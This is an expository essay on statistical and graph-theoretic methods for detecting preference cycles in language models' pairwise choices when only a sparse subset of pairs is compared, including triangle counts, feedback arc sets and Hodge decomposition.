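# Detecting preference cycles in language models when only some pairs are compared

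## Preference cycles and how a language model's choices are collected

A preference cycle is a set of choices that runs in a circle. Suppose someone picks a kayak over a coffee mug, the mug over a pet parrot, and the parrot over the kayak. Each choice is fine by itself, but together they can't be represented by giving each item a number for how much the chooser wants it. The kayak's number would have to be higher than the mug's, the mug's higher than the parrot's, and the parrot's higher than the kayak's, which is impossible.

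Economists call such a number a utility. For utilities to exist, the preferences must be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two items, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If a finite set of preferences meets both conditions, some utility function reproduces all of them, but no utility function can reproduce a set that contains a cycle.

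Someone whose preferences form a cycle can also lose money. A person with the preferences above who holds the mug will pay a cent to swap it for the kayak, another cent to swap the kayak for the parrot, and a third to get the mug back. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) raise this "money pump" as a practical worry because people now let language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make decisions about real money.

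In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They report that the probability of a preference cycle among three outcomes drops below 1% for the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and reports that they also passed its transitivity checks.

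In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models every pair from sets of 50 items. In one task, the models decided which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B formed a cycle, in which it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

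These studies used different models, questions and yardsticks, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But they also differ in how many of the possible pairs they asked about, and that turns out to matter a great deal. (In this literature "prefers" is shorthand. It means that the model picks one option more often than the other, and it implies nothing about what goes on inside.)

### Getting a choice out of a model

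The usual method is forced choice, which psychologists have long used on people. The researcher shows the model two options and requires it to choose one. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt lists two outcomes as option A and option B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) point out in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that this format makes the recorded choices complete by construction, because every question produces a winner. Researchers therefore only need to test whether the choices are transitive.

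A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because language models normally generate text by random draws from a probability distribution. The same prompt can produce "A" now and "B" a minute later. Some models also favour one letter regardless of what it stands for. Researchers therefore repeat the question many times and swap the two options for half of the repeats. Mazeika and colleagues collect ten answers in each order. These answers are used to estimate the choice probability, which is the probability that the model picks one item over another across repeated questions. If the kayak beats the mug nine times out of ten as option A and seven times out of ten as option B, it has won 16 of 20, and its estimated choice probability against the mug is 0.8.

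When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever of the two was option A. Averaging over both orders turns this into a choice probability of 0.5. They interpret the habit as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they have some evidence for that. GPT-4o's answers stopped depending on the order when they raised the sum to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000, and across many models the averaged answers gave utilities that predicted other choices better. Their interpretation seems plausible, but GPT-4o would have given the same twenty answers if it weakly preferred the car and had a stronger bias toward the letter A.

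Chawla and colleagues use more controls. They use four wordings of each question as well as both orders, and they replace "A" and "B" with random letters.

Even twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a choice probability. Regenwetter and colleagues treat the number of wins as binomial, provided that the answers are independent and the chooser doesn't change between them. In experiments with people, researchers add decoy questions so that participants don't simply repeat answers they remember. Independence is easier to defend for a language model that gets each question in a fresh conversation, because it has no access to its earlier answers. Even then, an item with a true choice probability of 0.6 in both orders will be chosen fewer than ten times out of twenty about one time in eight, and exactly ten times nearly as often.

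When a model's internals are open to inspection, Buchanan and Foster can measure its choices without repeating questions. Before a model emits a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could emit. They convert the logits for "A" and "B" directly into a choice probability. This captures only the answer a model gives without reasoning first. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they ask each question repeatedly instead.

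### Graphs, triads and what counts as a cycle

A comparison graph has a point for every item and an edge between two points if the model has been asked to compare that pair. Its density is the share of all possible pairs that have an edge. Any three items form a triad, even if the model was never asked to compare them. A triad with all three edges is a closed triangle.

A small example shows how far apart density and closed triangles can be. Add a horse and a $10 note to the kayak, the mug and the parrot. Five items make ten pairs and, as it happens, ten triads. Suppose the researcher asks about these six pairs:

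- kayak and mug
- mug and parrot
- kayak and parrot
- parrot and horse
- horse and $10
- kayak and $10

Although the density is 60%, only one of the ten triads is closed, the one made of the kayak, the mug and the parrot. Each of the other nine lacks at least one answer, so no three-item cycle can show up in it, however inconsistent the model's preferences are.

Within a closed triangle, the next step is to turn each pair's choice probabilities into a direction. The item that the model picks more than half the time has the majority preference. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, credits the economists Block and Marschak with defining preference by this 50% mark. Three pairs with two possible winners each give eight patterns. Six are ordinary rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A triad with a cycle is called a cyclic triad, and the cycle rate is the share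 of examined triads that are cyclic. The rate depends on which triads are examined, so a cycle rate for closed triangles is a different quantity from a cycle rate for all triads.

If majority preferences contain no cycle, the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 0.5, then P(x over z) is also at least 0.5. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as the greater of the other two probabilities. Intuitively, if x beats y and y beats z, then x and z are further apart than the items in either of the other pairs, so x should beat z at least as reliably.

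*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of choices that meet the weak condition but not the strong one. A chooser takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. All three majority choices match the ranking A, B, C, so there is no cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because 70% is less than 90%.

This seems to be the usual case in people. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who judged that there was little evidence of people violating the weak condition but plenty of them violating the strong one.

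Another test is whether the chooser follows a single ranking on every pair with at least some minimum probability. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses minimums of 0.5 and 0.9. The 0.5 requirement amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. The 0.9 requirement is much stricter, and the 90–90–70 chooser fails it on the last pair. So a model's preferences can be transitive under one definition but not another.

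### Random utility models

Researchers usually want to estimate utilities as well as choice probabilities, and because real choices vary, they need a model that combines utilities with variation. In a random utility model, each item's utility is drawn at random every time the question is asked, and the chooser picks the item with the higher draw. The chooser nearly always picks the item with the higher average utility when the gap between the averages is large, but picks each item about half the time when the gap is small.

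Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, names two models as the ones that researchers most commonly apply. The Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each item x an independent, normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). In the form that Mazeika and colleagues fit to language models, the choice probability is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2$$

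Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 each, x wins 92% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score θ and no standard deviation of its own:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{\theta(x)}}{e^{\theta(x)}+e^{\theta(y)}}$$

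If x scores one point more than y, x beats y 73% of the time. If y also scores one point more than z, x must beat z 88% of the time.

In both models the item with the higher mean or score has the majority preference, always. Majorities therefore line up with the numbers, and they cannot cycle. A cycle in the true choice probabilities, as opposed to one that comes from a small sample, refutes both models at once. (The fitted utilities may still predict most choices well, which is a separate problem.)

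The strong condition is a less reliable test of whether choices come from a single set of utilities, because a Thurstonian model with unequal standard deviations can violate it. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the condition, which is true of the models they have in mind, such as Bradley–Terry, where every item carries the same amount of noise. But suppose three items have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first item beats the second 92% of the time, the second beats the third 57% of the time, and the first beats the third only 69% of the time. These choices violate the strong condition even though a single set of utilities produced them all. Mazeika and colleagues let the standard deviation differ from item to item, so a majority cycle would refute their model, but a violation of the strong condition alone would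 not.

Such a cycle can arise even when preferences are transitive at any given time. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser who lets a student propose two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and always takes the nearer one. She teaches next to A on Mondays, next to B on Wednesdays and next to C on Fridays. By distance, her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB, each of which is transitive. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time, which is a majority cycle. Her utilities for the three places move together from day to day, which the Thurstonian model rules out because it draws each utility independently.

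A mixture of rankings cannot explain the 90–90–70 chooser, even though this chooser shows no majority cycle. If A beats B in 90% of cases and B beats C in 90%, both must happen together in at least 80% of cases. A chooser with a consistent ranking takes A over C in all of those cases, so any mixture of rankings would produce A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

For this reason, Regenwetter and colleagues recommend giving up weak stochastic transitivity as a model of an individual's transitive preferences. Chawla and colleagues apply the adviser's story to language models and suggest that one model's answers may come from several rankings, each consistent. They may be right, but researchers usually claim that one utility per item represents a language model's choices, and a majority cycle counts against that claim even if the answers come from several consistent rankings.

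### The cost of asking everything

The obvious way to look for cycles is to ask about every pair, which means N(N − 1)/2 pairs for N items. The psychologist Amos Tversky's main experiment of 1969, which shaped much of the later work on people, used five gambles and so had ten pairs. He presented each pair 20 times, for a total of 200 questions per participant. Each of Chawla and colleagues' sets has 50 items and so 1,225 pairs, which is still manageable for a computer.

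A set of 500 items has 124,750 pairs. At 20 answers per pair, a complete design requires 2,495,000 answers from one model and more than 57 million from 23 models. Reading choice probabilities from logits would reduce this to two passes per pair, one for each order, but this only works for models with open internals and doesn't reduce the number of pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs. Their rule sets the number at about 2N log₂ N, which for 500 items gives 8,965 pairs, a density of 7.2%. Each item is compared with about 36 of the 499 others on average. This takes 179,300 answers per model, about a fourteenth of the number needed to cover every pair. An algorithm chooses most of the pairs based on the answers already given, which is called active pair selection.

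This may well be enough to estimate 500 utilities. Cycles are harder to detect, because a three-item cycle can appear only when all three pairs in a triad have been compared. Five hundred items make 20,708,500 triads, and with only 7.2% of pairs compared, a tiny share of those triads are closed. The question is what these comparisons can show about cycles among all 500 items, given that an algorithm with a different purpose picked most of the pairs.

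## How many closed triangles a sparse design contains

If a researcher picks pairs at random, it is easy to work out how many closed triangles to expect. Suppose the researcher includes each pair with probability p and decides about each one separately. A triad is closed only if all three of its pairs make it in, which happens with probability p × p × p. N items make N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triads, so the expected number of closed triangles is

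$$\frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6}\,p^3$$

This is a standard result about random graphs. *A local central limit theorem for triangles in a random graph* (Gilmer and Kopparty, 2014) starts from it to show that the count follows a bell curve in large graphs with a fixed p. In a large design, p is nearly equal to the density. The formula cubes p, so comparing half as many pairs gives about an eighth as many closed triangles.

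The formula is simpler in terms of d, the mean number of partners per item, where an item's partners are the other items the model compares it with. Since d = p(N − 1), the expected number of closed triangles is d³/6 multiplied by N(N − 2)/(N − 1)². For 500 items, the second factor is 0.999996, so for practical purposes the expected number is d³/6 and, for a given d, barely depends on the number of items.

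### The count for 500 items

With Mazeika and colleagues' 8,965 pairs, each of the 500 items has 35.9 partners on average. The cube of 35.9 divided by six is about 7,700. Of the 20.7 million triads, about one in 2,700 is therefore closed, or 0.037%. The same reasoning gives the number of triads with two, one or no pairs compared:

| Pairs compared within the triad | Expected number of triads | Share of all triads |
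|---|---|---|
| None | 16,557,000 | 80.0% |
| One | 3,846,000 | 18.6% |
| Two | 298,000 | 1.4% |
| Three (closed) | 7,700 | 0.037% |

Luck barely changes these numbers. *On moderate deviations in Poisson approximation* (2019) gives a formula for the variance of the triangle count, and here it implies a standard deviation of about 250. Most of that comes from letting the number of pairs vary. If the researcher fixes it at 8,965, the standard deviation falls to about 90, so nearly every random design of this size has between 7,400 and 8,000 closed triangles. (Mazeika and colleagues let an algorithm pick most of their pairs, so their own count may well fall outside this range.)

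Each of the 298,000 triads with two pairs compared is one pair short of being closed. There are 39 such triads for every closed triangle.

No statistical method can determine how a language model would choose between two options it was never asked to compare. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test of whether choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, but only for the pairs that the researcher has observed. For any other pair, the data would look the same whether the language model's true choice probability matched the Bradley–Terry prediction or was quite different. A researcher can predict the missing choice from fitted utilities, but such predictions are transitive by construction.

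Some of the compared pairs also provide no information about three-item cycles. For any compared pair, each of the other 498 items completes a closed triangle with probability p², or about 0.5%, so the pair belongs to 2.6 closed triangles on average. The chance that it belongs to none is (1 − p²)⁴⁹⁸, or 7.6%. The model could therefore reverse its answers on about 680 compared pairs without creating or removing any visible three-item cycles.

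### What happens as the list of items grows

The expected number of closed triangles is d³/6, where d is the number of partners per item, so adding items while keeping d fixed does not increase it. With 36 partners per item, the expected count is about 7,800 for both 500 and 50,000 items, even though the number of triads grows a millionfold.

The count is slightly lower if every item has exactly d partners rather than d on average. *Finite covers of random 3-manifolds*, a topology paper that uses such graphs, quotes a theorem of Bollobás that implies an expected (d − 1)³/6 closed triangles. The d becomes d − 1 because two items that share a partner have each used one of their d comparisons on it, leaving each with d − 1 in which they could be compared with each other.

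For 36 partners this gives 7,146 triangles. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes graphs with vastly more items than partners. According to *Eigenvalue fluctuations for random regular graphs* (2014), the strongest earlier version requires (d − 1)⁵ to be much smaller than the number of items when the longest loops considered are triangles. Here (d − 1)⁵ is 52.5 million, and there are only 500 items.

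The theorem is more useful for very sparse designs. If each item has exactly three partners, the expected number of closed triangles is 8/6, or 1.33, regardless of the number of items. The count then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare and nearly independent events, so about a quarter of these designs contain no closed triangles. Erdős and Rényi had already found the same kind of limit in 1960 for graphs with a fixed mean number of partners, according to *A Quantitative Local Limit Theorem for Triangles in Random Graphs* (2016).

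Mazeika and colleagues' rule does better than a fixed number of partners, but not by much. With 2N log₂ N pairs, the mean number of partners is 4 log₂ N, so the expected number of closed triangles grows as the cube of log N:

| Items | Pairs compared | Density | Expected closed triangles | Share of all triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 564 | 46% | 1,900 | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8,965 | 7.2% | 7,700 | 0.037% |
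| 5,000 | 122,877 | 0.98% | 19,800 | 0.000095% |

Going from 50 items to 5,000 multiplies the number of triads by about a million and the number of closed triangles by about ten.

A budget of this size makes sense if the goal is a ranking. Ranking all the items requires a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of compared pairs links any two items. Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, note that a random graph is very likely to be connected once its density exceeds (ln N)/N by some margin. For 500 items the threshold is about 1,550 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues have nearly six times that. But a random design at the threshold would contain only about 40 closed triangles, so it could be good enough to rank 500 items and still be nearly useless for finding three-item cycles.

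Keeping the share of closed triads constant takes many more pairs, because the density has to stay constant too. Closing 1% of all triads requires a density of 21.5%. That is about 26,900 pairs for 500 items (three times the number the rule gives) and 2.7 million pairs for 5,000 items (22 times).

### Trees and independent loops

A connected graph needs at least N − 1 pairs. A connected graph with exactly this many is a tree, which contains no loops. The researcher can't find any inconsistency with a tree, because for any answers, some set of utilities fits them perfectly.

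Take a chain of four pairs, in which the model picks the kayak over the mug 80% of the time, the mug over the parrot 80%, the parrot over the horse 30%, and the horse over the $10 note 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(P/(1 − P)). Give the kayak a score of 0. The mug must then score −1.39, the parrot −2.77, the horse −1.93 and the note −2.33. These five scores reproduce all four choice probabilities exactly. With four different probabilities, five other scores would do the same, even if the model had picked its answers by tossing coins. (A choice probability of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite gap between scores, but large finite gaps get as close as one likes.)

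Now suppose the researcher also asks about the kayak and the parrot. The scores already imply that the kayak should win 94% of the time. The model's answers may or may not agree, so this is the first pair that can show an inconsistency. In *The Network HHD* (2020), Strang, Abbott and Thomas use this construction to count such pairs. They start from a tree that connects all the items, and each further pair closes one new loop. A connected graph with M pairs and N items therefore has

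$$L = M - N + 1$$

independent loops. This number is a count of the chances to be inconsistent.

The six-pair example with the kayak, the mug, the parrot, the horse and the $10 note has 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 independent loops. One is the closed triangle of kayak, mug and parrot. The other goes from the kayak to the parrot, the horse, the note and back to the kayak. A third loop goes through all five items, but it isn't independent, because it must be consistent if the other two are.

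A loop is "consistent" here only if the log-odds around it add up to zero, as they always do under the Bradley–Terry model. A loop can fail this test without containing a preference cycle. For example, the 90–90–70 chooser has no majority cycle, but the sum of the log-odds differs from zero by 3.5. Every majority cycle runs around a loop and fails the test, so a graph without loops can't show cycles of any length.

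Mazeika and colleagues' design looks far less sparse by this count. If its graph is connected, it has 8,965 − 500 + 1 = 8,466 independent loops. 499 of the pairs are enough to determine the scores, and the results for the other 94% could be inconsistent with them.

Strang and colleagues also calculate the size of this effect for a chooser with no real preferences. They split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. If the log-odds are independent random noise with equal variance, the cyclic part makes up L/M of their total squared size on average. That share is zero for a tree, 33% for the six-pair example, 94.4% for 8,965 pairs among 500 items and 99.6% for all 124,750 pairs. Sparse designs therefore make noise look more transitive, as Strang and colleagues warn, but at a density of 7.2% the effect on this measure is small.

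The sparse design contains only 0.037% of the complete design's closed triads but 6.8% of its independent loops. The shares differ this much because triads overlap heavily. The complete graph on 500 items has 20.7 million triads but only 124,251 independent loops, which is the number of triads that contain any given item. If the log-odds sum to zero around every triad containing that item, they must also sum to zero around every other triad.

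Majority cycles don't imply one another as reliably. If the model prefers the kayak to everything else, no triad containing the kayak is cyclic, but the other 499 items can still form many cycles. For majority cycles, it therefore matters where the closed triangles are in the graph.

### Scattered cycles and confined cycles

A random design of this size can detect a general tendency toward cyclic preferences, even though its 7,700 closed triangles are a tiny share of the 20.7 million triads. If 1% of all triads are cyclic and they are spread evenly across the items, about 77 of the closed triangles should be cyclic. If only 0.1% are cyclic, seven or eight should be, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 2,000.

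A sparse design can also detect a single item that is involved in many cycles. Each item belongs to 46 closed triangles on average. Suppose a model ranks 499 items consistently but chooses at random whenever it compares one of them with the remaining item, the parrot. About a quarter of the triads containing the parrot will be cyclic, and 11 or 12 of those should be among the closed triangles.

Sparse designs fail when the cycles are confined to a small group of items. Suppose the model ranks 490 outcomes consistently and places the remaining ten next to one another in that ranking, but its choices among those ten go in circles. The ten items make 45 pairs, and a random design includes about three of them. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, quote a formula from Kendall and Smith for the number of cyclic triads when a chooser has compared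 all pairs of n items:

$$\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24}-\frac{1}{8}\sum_i(\text{wins}_i-\text{losses}_i)^2$$

With ten items, each has nine opponents, so its wins and losses must differ by at least one. This limits the group to at most 40 cyclic triads. At that maximum, the chance that any of them is closed is below 1.5%, so the researcher would almost certainly report no three-item cycles even though the model's preferences within the group were as circular as possible.

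Larger groups are easier to detect, but the chance of detection rises slowly with size. For 20 items with the maximum number of cyclic triads, the chance of seeing at least one is at most 12%. The group has to reach about 40 items before the researcher can expect to see one. The athlete, the executive and the old woman in Chawla and colleagues' runaway-car task form a single cyclic triad. If those three were part of a list of 500, the chance of seeing the triad would be one in 2,700.

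Forty cyclic triads out of 20.7 million would raise the overall cycle rate by only 0.0002 percentage points. They could still matter, because the outcomes that people care most about may well form a small group. One of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes is that the model stops an attempt to shut it down. If ten of the 500 outcomes concerned shutdown, a very low cycle rate over the whole list would be almost no evidence of whether the model's preferences among those ten were coherent. Asking about all 45 pairs among the ten, 20 times each, would take 900 answers, about half a percent of the 179,300 that the full design already requires.

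## Finding cycles longer than three when triangles are missing

A preference cycle can include any number of items. If the researcher has compared every pair and found no ties, checking triads is enough to detect any cycle, because a longer cycle always comes with a cyclic triad. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E, and E over A. If it picks C over A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad. If it picks A over C, then A, C, D and E form a cycle with one item fewer. In that case, A, C and D form a cyclic triad if the model picks D over A, and A, D and E form one if it picks A over D. Repeating this step shortens a cycle of any length until a cyclic triad is found.

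The argument breaks down if the researcher never asked about A and C. Suppose the model picks the kayak over the mug, the mug over the parrot, the parrot over the horse, and the horse over the kayak, and the researcher skips the other two pairs. These choices form a cycle, but the graph has no closed triangles, so a researcher who only checks closed triangles will miss it. Yet any answer to either missing question would create a cyclic triad:

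| Missing pair | If the model picks | Cyclic triad |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak and parrot | Kayak | Kayak, parrot, horse |
| Kayak and parrot | Parrot | Kayak, mug, parrot |
| Mug and horse | Mug | Mug, horse, kayak |
| Mug and horse | Horse | Mug, parrot, horse |

If four items form a preference cycle and the two remaining pairs have not been compared, exactly two of the four triads must be cyclic, whichever way those comparisons would turn out. The researcher can't tell which two without asking about the missing pairs.

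Longer cycles force more cyclic triads. Mathematicians call a complete set of strict preferences a tournament, as in a league where every team plays every other team once and no game ends in a draw. Moon (1966), in *On subtournaments of a tournament*, proved that if a cycle passes through all k items of a tournament, the tournament contains at least k − 2 cyclic triads. (He credits this case to a textbook by Harary, Norman and Cartwright.)

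His proof removes one item at a time. He shows that such a tournament always has another cycle that leaves out exactly one item, and that this item belongs to at least one cyclic triad. Each item beyond the third therefore adds at least one cyclic triad. An item on the original cycle must belong to a triad because it beats some items and loses to others. If the item is the kayak, the cycle leads from an item the kayak beats to an item that beats the kayak. Somewhere along the way, an item from the first group must beat an item from the second, and these two form a cyclic triad with the kayak.

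A ten-item cycle in sparse data guarantees at least eight cyclic triads among those items, however the model would answer the missing questions, as long as it has no ties. Moon also shows that this bound, k − 2 for a cycle of k items, can't be improved. The bound is reached when the items can be lined up so that the model picks each item over the next one but otherwise picks the later item, because the only cyclic triads are then the k − 2 runs of three neighbours.

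Sparse designs have many more long loops than closed triangles. A random design with 8,965 pairs among 500 items contains about 7,700 closed triangles and 206,000 four-item loops, and 86% of these loops have neither diagonal. If the model chose at random on every pair, about 1,900 of the closed triangles (a quarter) and 26,000 of the four-item loops (an eighth) would be cycles.

Looking for longer loops hardly helps detect cycles confined to a small group, such as ten neighbouring outcomes in an otherwise consistent ranking. Only about three pairs within the group are compared, and in more than 93% of random designs, these pairs don't form a loop of any length.

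### Searching the whole graph

Cycles can be found without listing them one by one. The methods below start by drawing an arrow between the two items in each compared pair, from the one with the majority preference to the other.

Topological sorting tests for cycles of every length at once. The researcher repeatedly removes an item that no remaining item beats. If this removes every item, the order of removal is a ranking that agrees with every answer. If some items can't be removed, each of them loses to another remaining item. The researcher can then start at any remaining item and keep moving to one that beats it, eventually returning to an item already visited, which reveals a cycle. The running time grows in proportion to the number of items plus the number of compared pairs, so a computer can sort 500 items with 8,965 pairs in a fraction of a second.

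The test only shows whether a cycle exists, and a little noise is enough to create one. Suppose a model's preferences are perfectly consistent, but sampling error reverses one recorded majority in a thousand, regardless of how far apart the items are. In a random design, these nine or so wrong majorities should create about eight three-item cycles and almost seventy four-item cycles. Real errors create fewer cycles because they mostly affect close pairs, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking doesn't create a cycle. But a list of 500 outcomes probably has so many close pairs that some errors will create cycles anyway.

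The next method locates the cycles by finding strongly connected components. Two items belong to the same component if each can be reached from the other by following the arrows. Every cycle lies within one component, and every component with more than one item contains a cycle. Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components with about as much computation as topological sorting. *ELSPR* (2025) applies it to language models that judge pairs of answers, and uses the share of answers in components of size three or more as a measure of intransitivity.

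*BlitzRank* (2026), a method for ranking items with a language model, treats all the items in a component as tied. Merging each component into a single point leaves no cycles. The method also relies on the fact that each component found from some of the comparisons lies inside a component of the complete tournament, so further comparisons can merge components but never split them. This matters for sparse designs because missing pairs can make components look too small but not too large, provided that the recorded majorities are right.

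If some comparisons are wrong, the strongly connected components can grow very quickly. Suppose a model ranks 500 items consistently over all 124,750 pairs, except that it picks the last item over the first. The first item beats the 498 in between, each of those beats the last item, and the last beats the first. All 500 items are therefore in one component, so *ELSPR*'s measure would be 100%, even though only 498 of the 20.7 million triads (0.0024%) are cyclic.

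A model that chose at random would get the same 100%. Moon and Moser showed in *Almost all tournaments are irreducible* that nearly every large tournament consists of a single component, and the chance is about 96% with only ten items. Errors on close pairs can also produce a large component. Cycles that share an item belong to the same component, so a chain of small, overlapping cycles can join the top of a ranking to the bottom. The size of a component is therefore a poor measure of how inconsistent the model is.

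A better measure is the smallest number of answers one would have to reverse to remove every cycle. Graph theorists call a smallest set of such answers a minimum feedback arc set. The number is one for the model that made one mistake, and about 50,000 or more for a model that answers the same pairs at random. Slater (1961) used a count of this kind in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, and remarked that Kendall and Smith had justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience.

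The exact count can take very long to compute. Jiang and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time. But limits on the count are easy to find. For any ranking, the number of answers that contradict it is an upper limit. For any collection of cycles that share no pairs, the number of cycles is a lower limit, since each one needs at least one reversal. In the four-item example, both limits are one.

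This count rises more gradually with noise than component size does. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,965 pairs have a true choice probability of 0.6. With twenty answers per pair, about 125 of those 1,000 will have the wrong majority. If the other majorities are right, reversing those 125 would restore the true preferences, so the count is at most 125 if the true preferences are consistent.

The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers contradicts at most half of them, because every answer contradicts either a given ranking or its reverse. When every pair is compared, random answers already bring the number of contradicted answers fairly close to this maximum. The maximum also depends on which pairs are compared, and it is zero if they form a tree. The count therefore means little until the researcher compares it with what a transitive but noisy chooser would produce on the same pairs.

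### Splitting the log-odds into three parts

All these methods treat a 55% majority like a 95% majority. The Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues brought to ranking from geometry, uses both the direction and the strength of each preference. It can start from the log-odds, which add up to zero around every loop only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. It divides them into a part that item scores can explain, a part that comes from closed triangles, and a part that appears only in longer loops.

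The six-pair design with the kayak, the mug, the parrot, the horse and the $10 note is small enough to work through by hand. It has one closed triangle (kayak, mug, parrot) and one four-item loop (kayak, parrot, horse, note). Suppose the log-odds are those in the second column:

| Choice | Log-odds | Scores | Triangle part | Longer-loop part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over mug | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
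| Mug over parrot | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Kayak over parrot | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Parrot over horse | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Horse over $10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Kayak over $10 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

The negative number in the last row means the model picks the note over the kayak 55% of the time. The closed triangle is not cyclic, since the model picks the kayak over both the mug and the parrot. But the model picks the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over the horse, the horse over the note, and the note over the kayak, which is a four-item cycle.

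The first step is to find the scores whose differences fit the log-odds with the smallest sum of squared errors. They are 0.4 for the kayak, 0.2 for the mug, 0.1 for the parrot, and 0 for the horse and the note.

The next step is to add the log-odds around the closed triangle, which gives 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.9. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl. With only one triangle, the triangle part spreads the 0.9 evenly over its three pairs. The share for "kayak over parrot" is negative because the loop runs from the parrot back to the kayak. If several triangles share pairs, the researcher has to find each triangle's amount with a second least-squares fit.

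The remainder is the longer-loop part, which mathematicians call harmonic. It adds up to zero around the triangle (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4), so checking closed triangles cannot detect it, but it adds up to 2.2 around the four-item loop (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6).

The three parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total, which is 1.90 here. The scores account for 0.31 of this (16%), the triangle part for 0.27 (14%) and the longer-loop part for 1.32 (69%).

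The first fit takes little computation, growing at most with the cube of the number of items. The second can take much more, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that it grows with the ninth power of the number of items in the worst case, when every pair has been compared. But the second fit is unnecessary in that case, because the longer-loop part is always zero and the triangle part is whatever the scores leave over. In a sparse design with a few thousand closed triangles, the second fit is manageable.

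Noise affects all three parts. With twenty answers per pair and choice probabilities near 65%, each log-odds has a standard error of about 0.47. The triangle's sum of 0.9 is only about one standard error from zero, and the four-item loop's sum of 1.9 is about two. If a model always picks the same item in a pair, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers often add a small number to the wins and losses. After twenty wins out of twenty, adding 0.5 to each gives log-odds of 3.7, but adding 0.1 gives 5.3, so the sums around loops depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

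A non-zero sum around a loop does not always mean there is a majority cycle, as the 90–90–70 chooser showed. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov give an example in which A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. Adding the same amount β to the strength of A over B, B over C, and C over A breaks strong stochastic transitivity once β exceeds 0.5, but creates a majority cycle only once β exceeds 2. At β = 1, the cyclic part makes up a third of the total squared size, yet A still beats both B and C, and B still beats C.

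Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the triangle part is large and the longer-loop part is small, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of distant ones can be trusted. With a panel of food lovers, for example, the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas might be unclear while nearly everyone prefers caviar to all three.

This reading doesn't seem right in general. When every pair is compared, the longer-loop part is zero no matter how the model answers, so by this reading all inconsistency would be among close items. But the model that picked the last of 500 items over the first was inconsistent about the two most distant items on the list. The reading makes more sense if the researcher mostly compares items of similar rank, because then the closed triangles consist of close items.

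### When closed triangles are enough

Whether a longer-loop part can exist at all depends only on which pairs the researcher compared. In the four-item example it makes up everything that scores can't explain. Asking about the kayak and the parrot would split the loop into two closed triangles and turn all of it into the triangle part. Kahle (2012), in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*, worked out how dense a large random graph has to be for this to happen everywhere. The longer-loop part can almost certainly exist if the density p is between about 2/N and

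$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5\,\ln N}{N}}$$

and almost certainly cannot exist above that. For 500 items, the lower limit is 0.4% and the upper limit is 13.7%, or about 17,000 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues' 7.2% is well inside this range. With the same number of random pairs, a model could have log-odds that add up to zero around every closed triangle and still be inconsistent.

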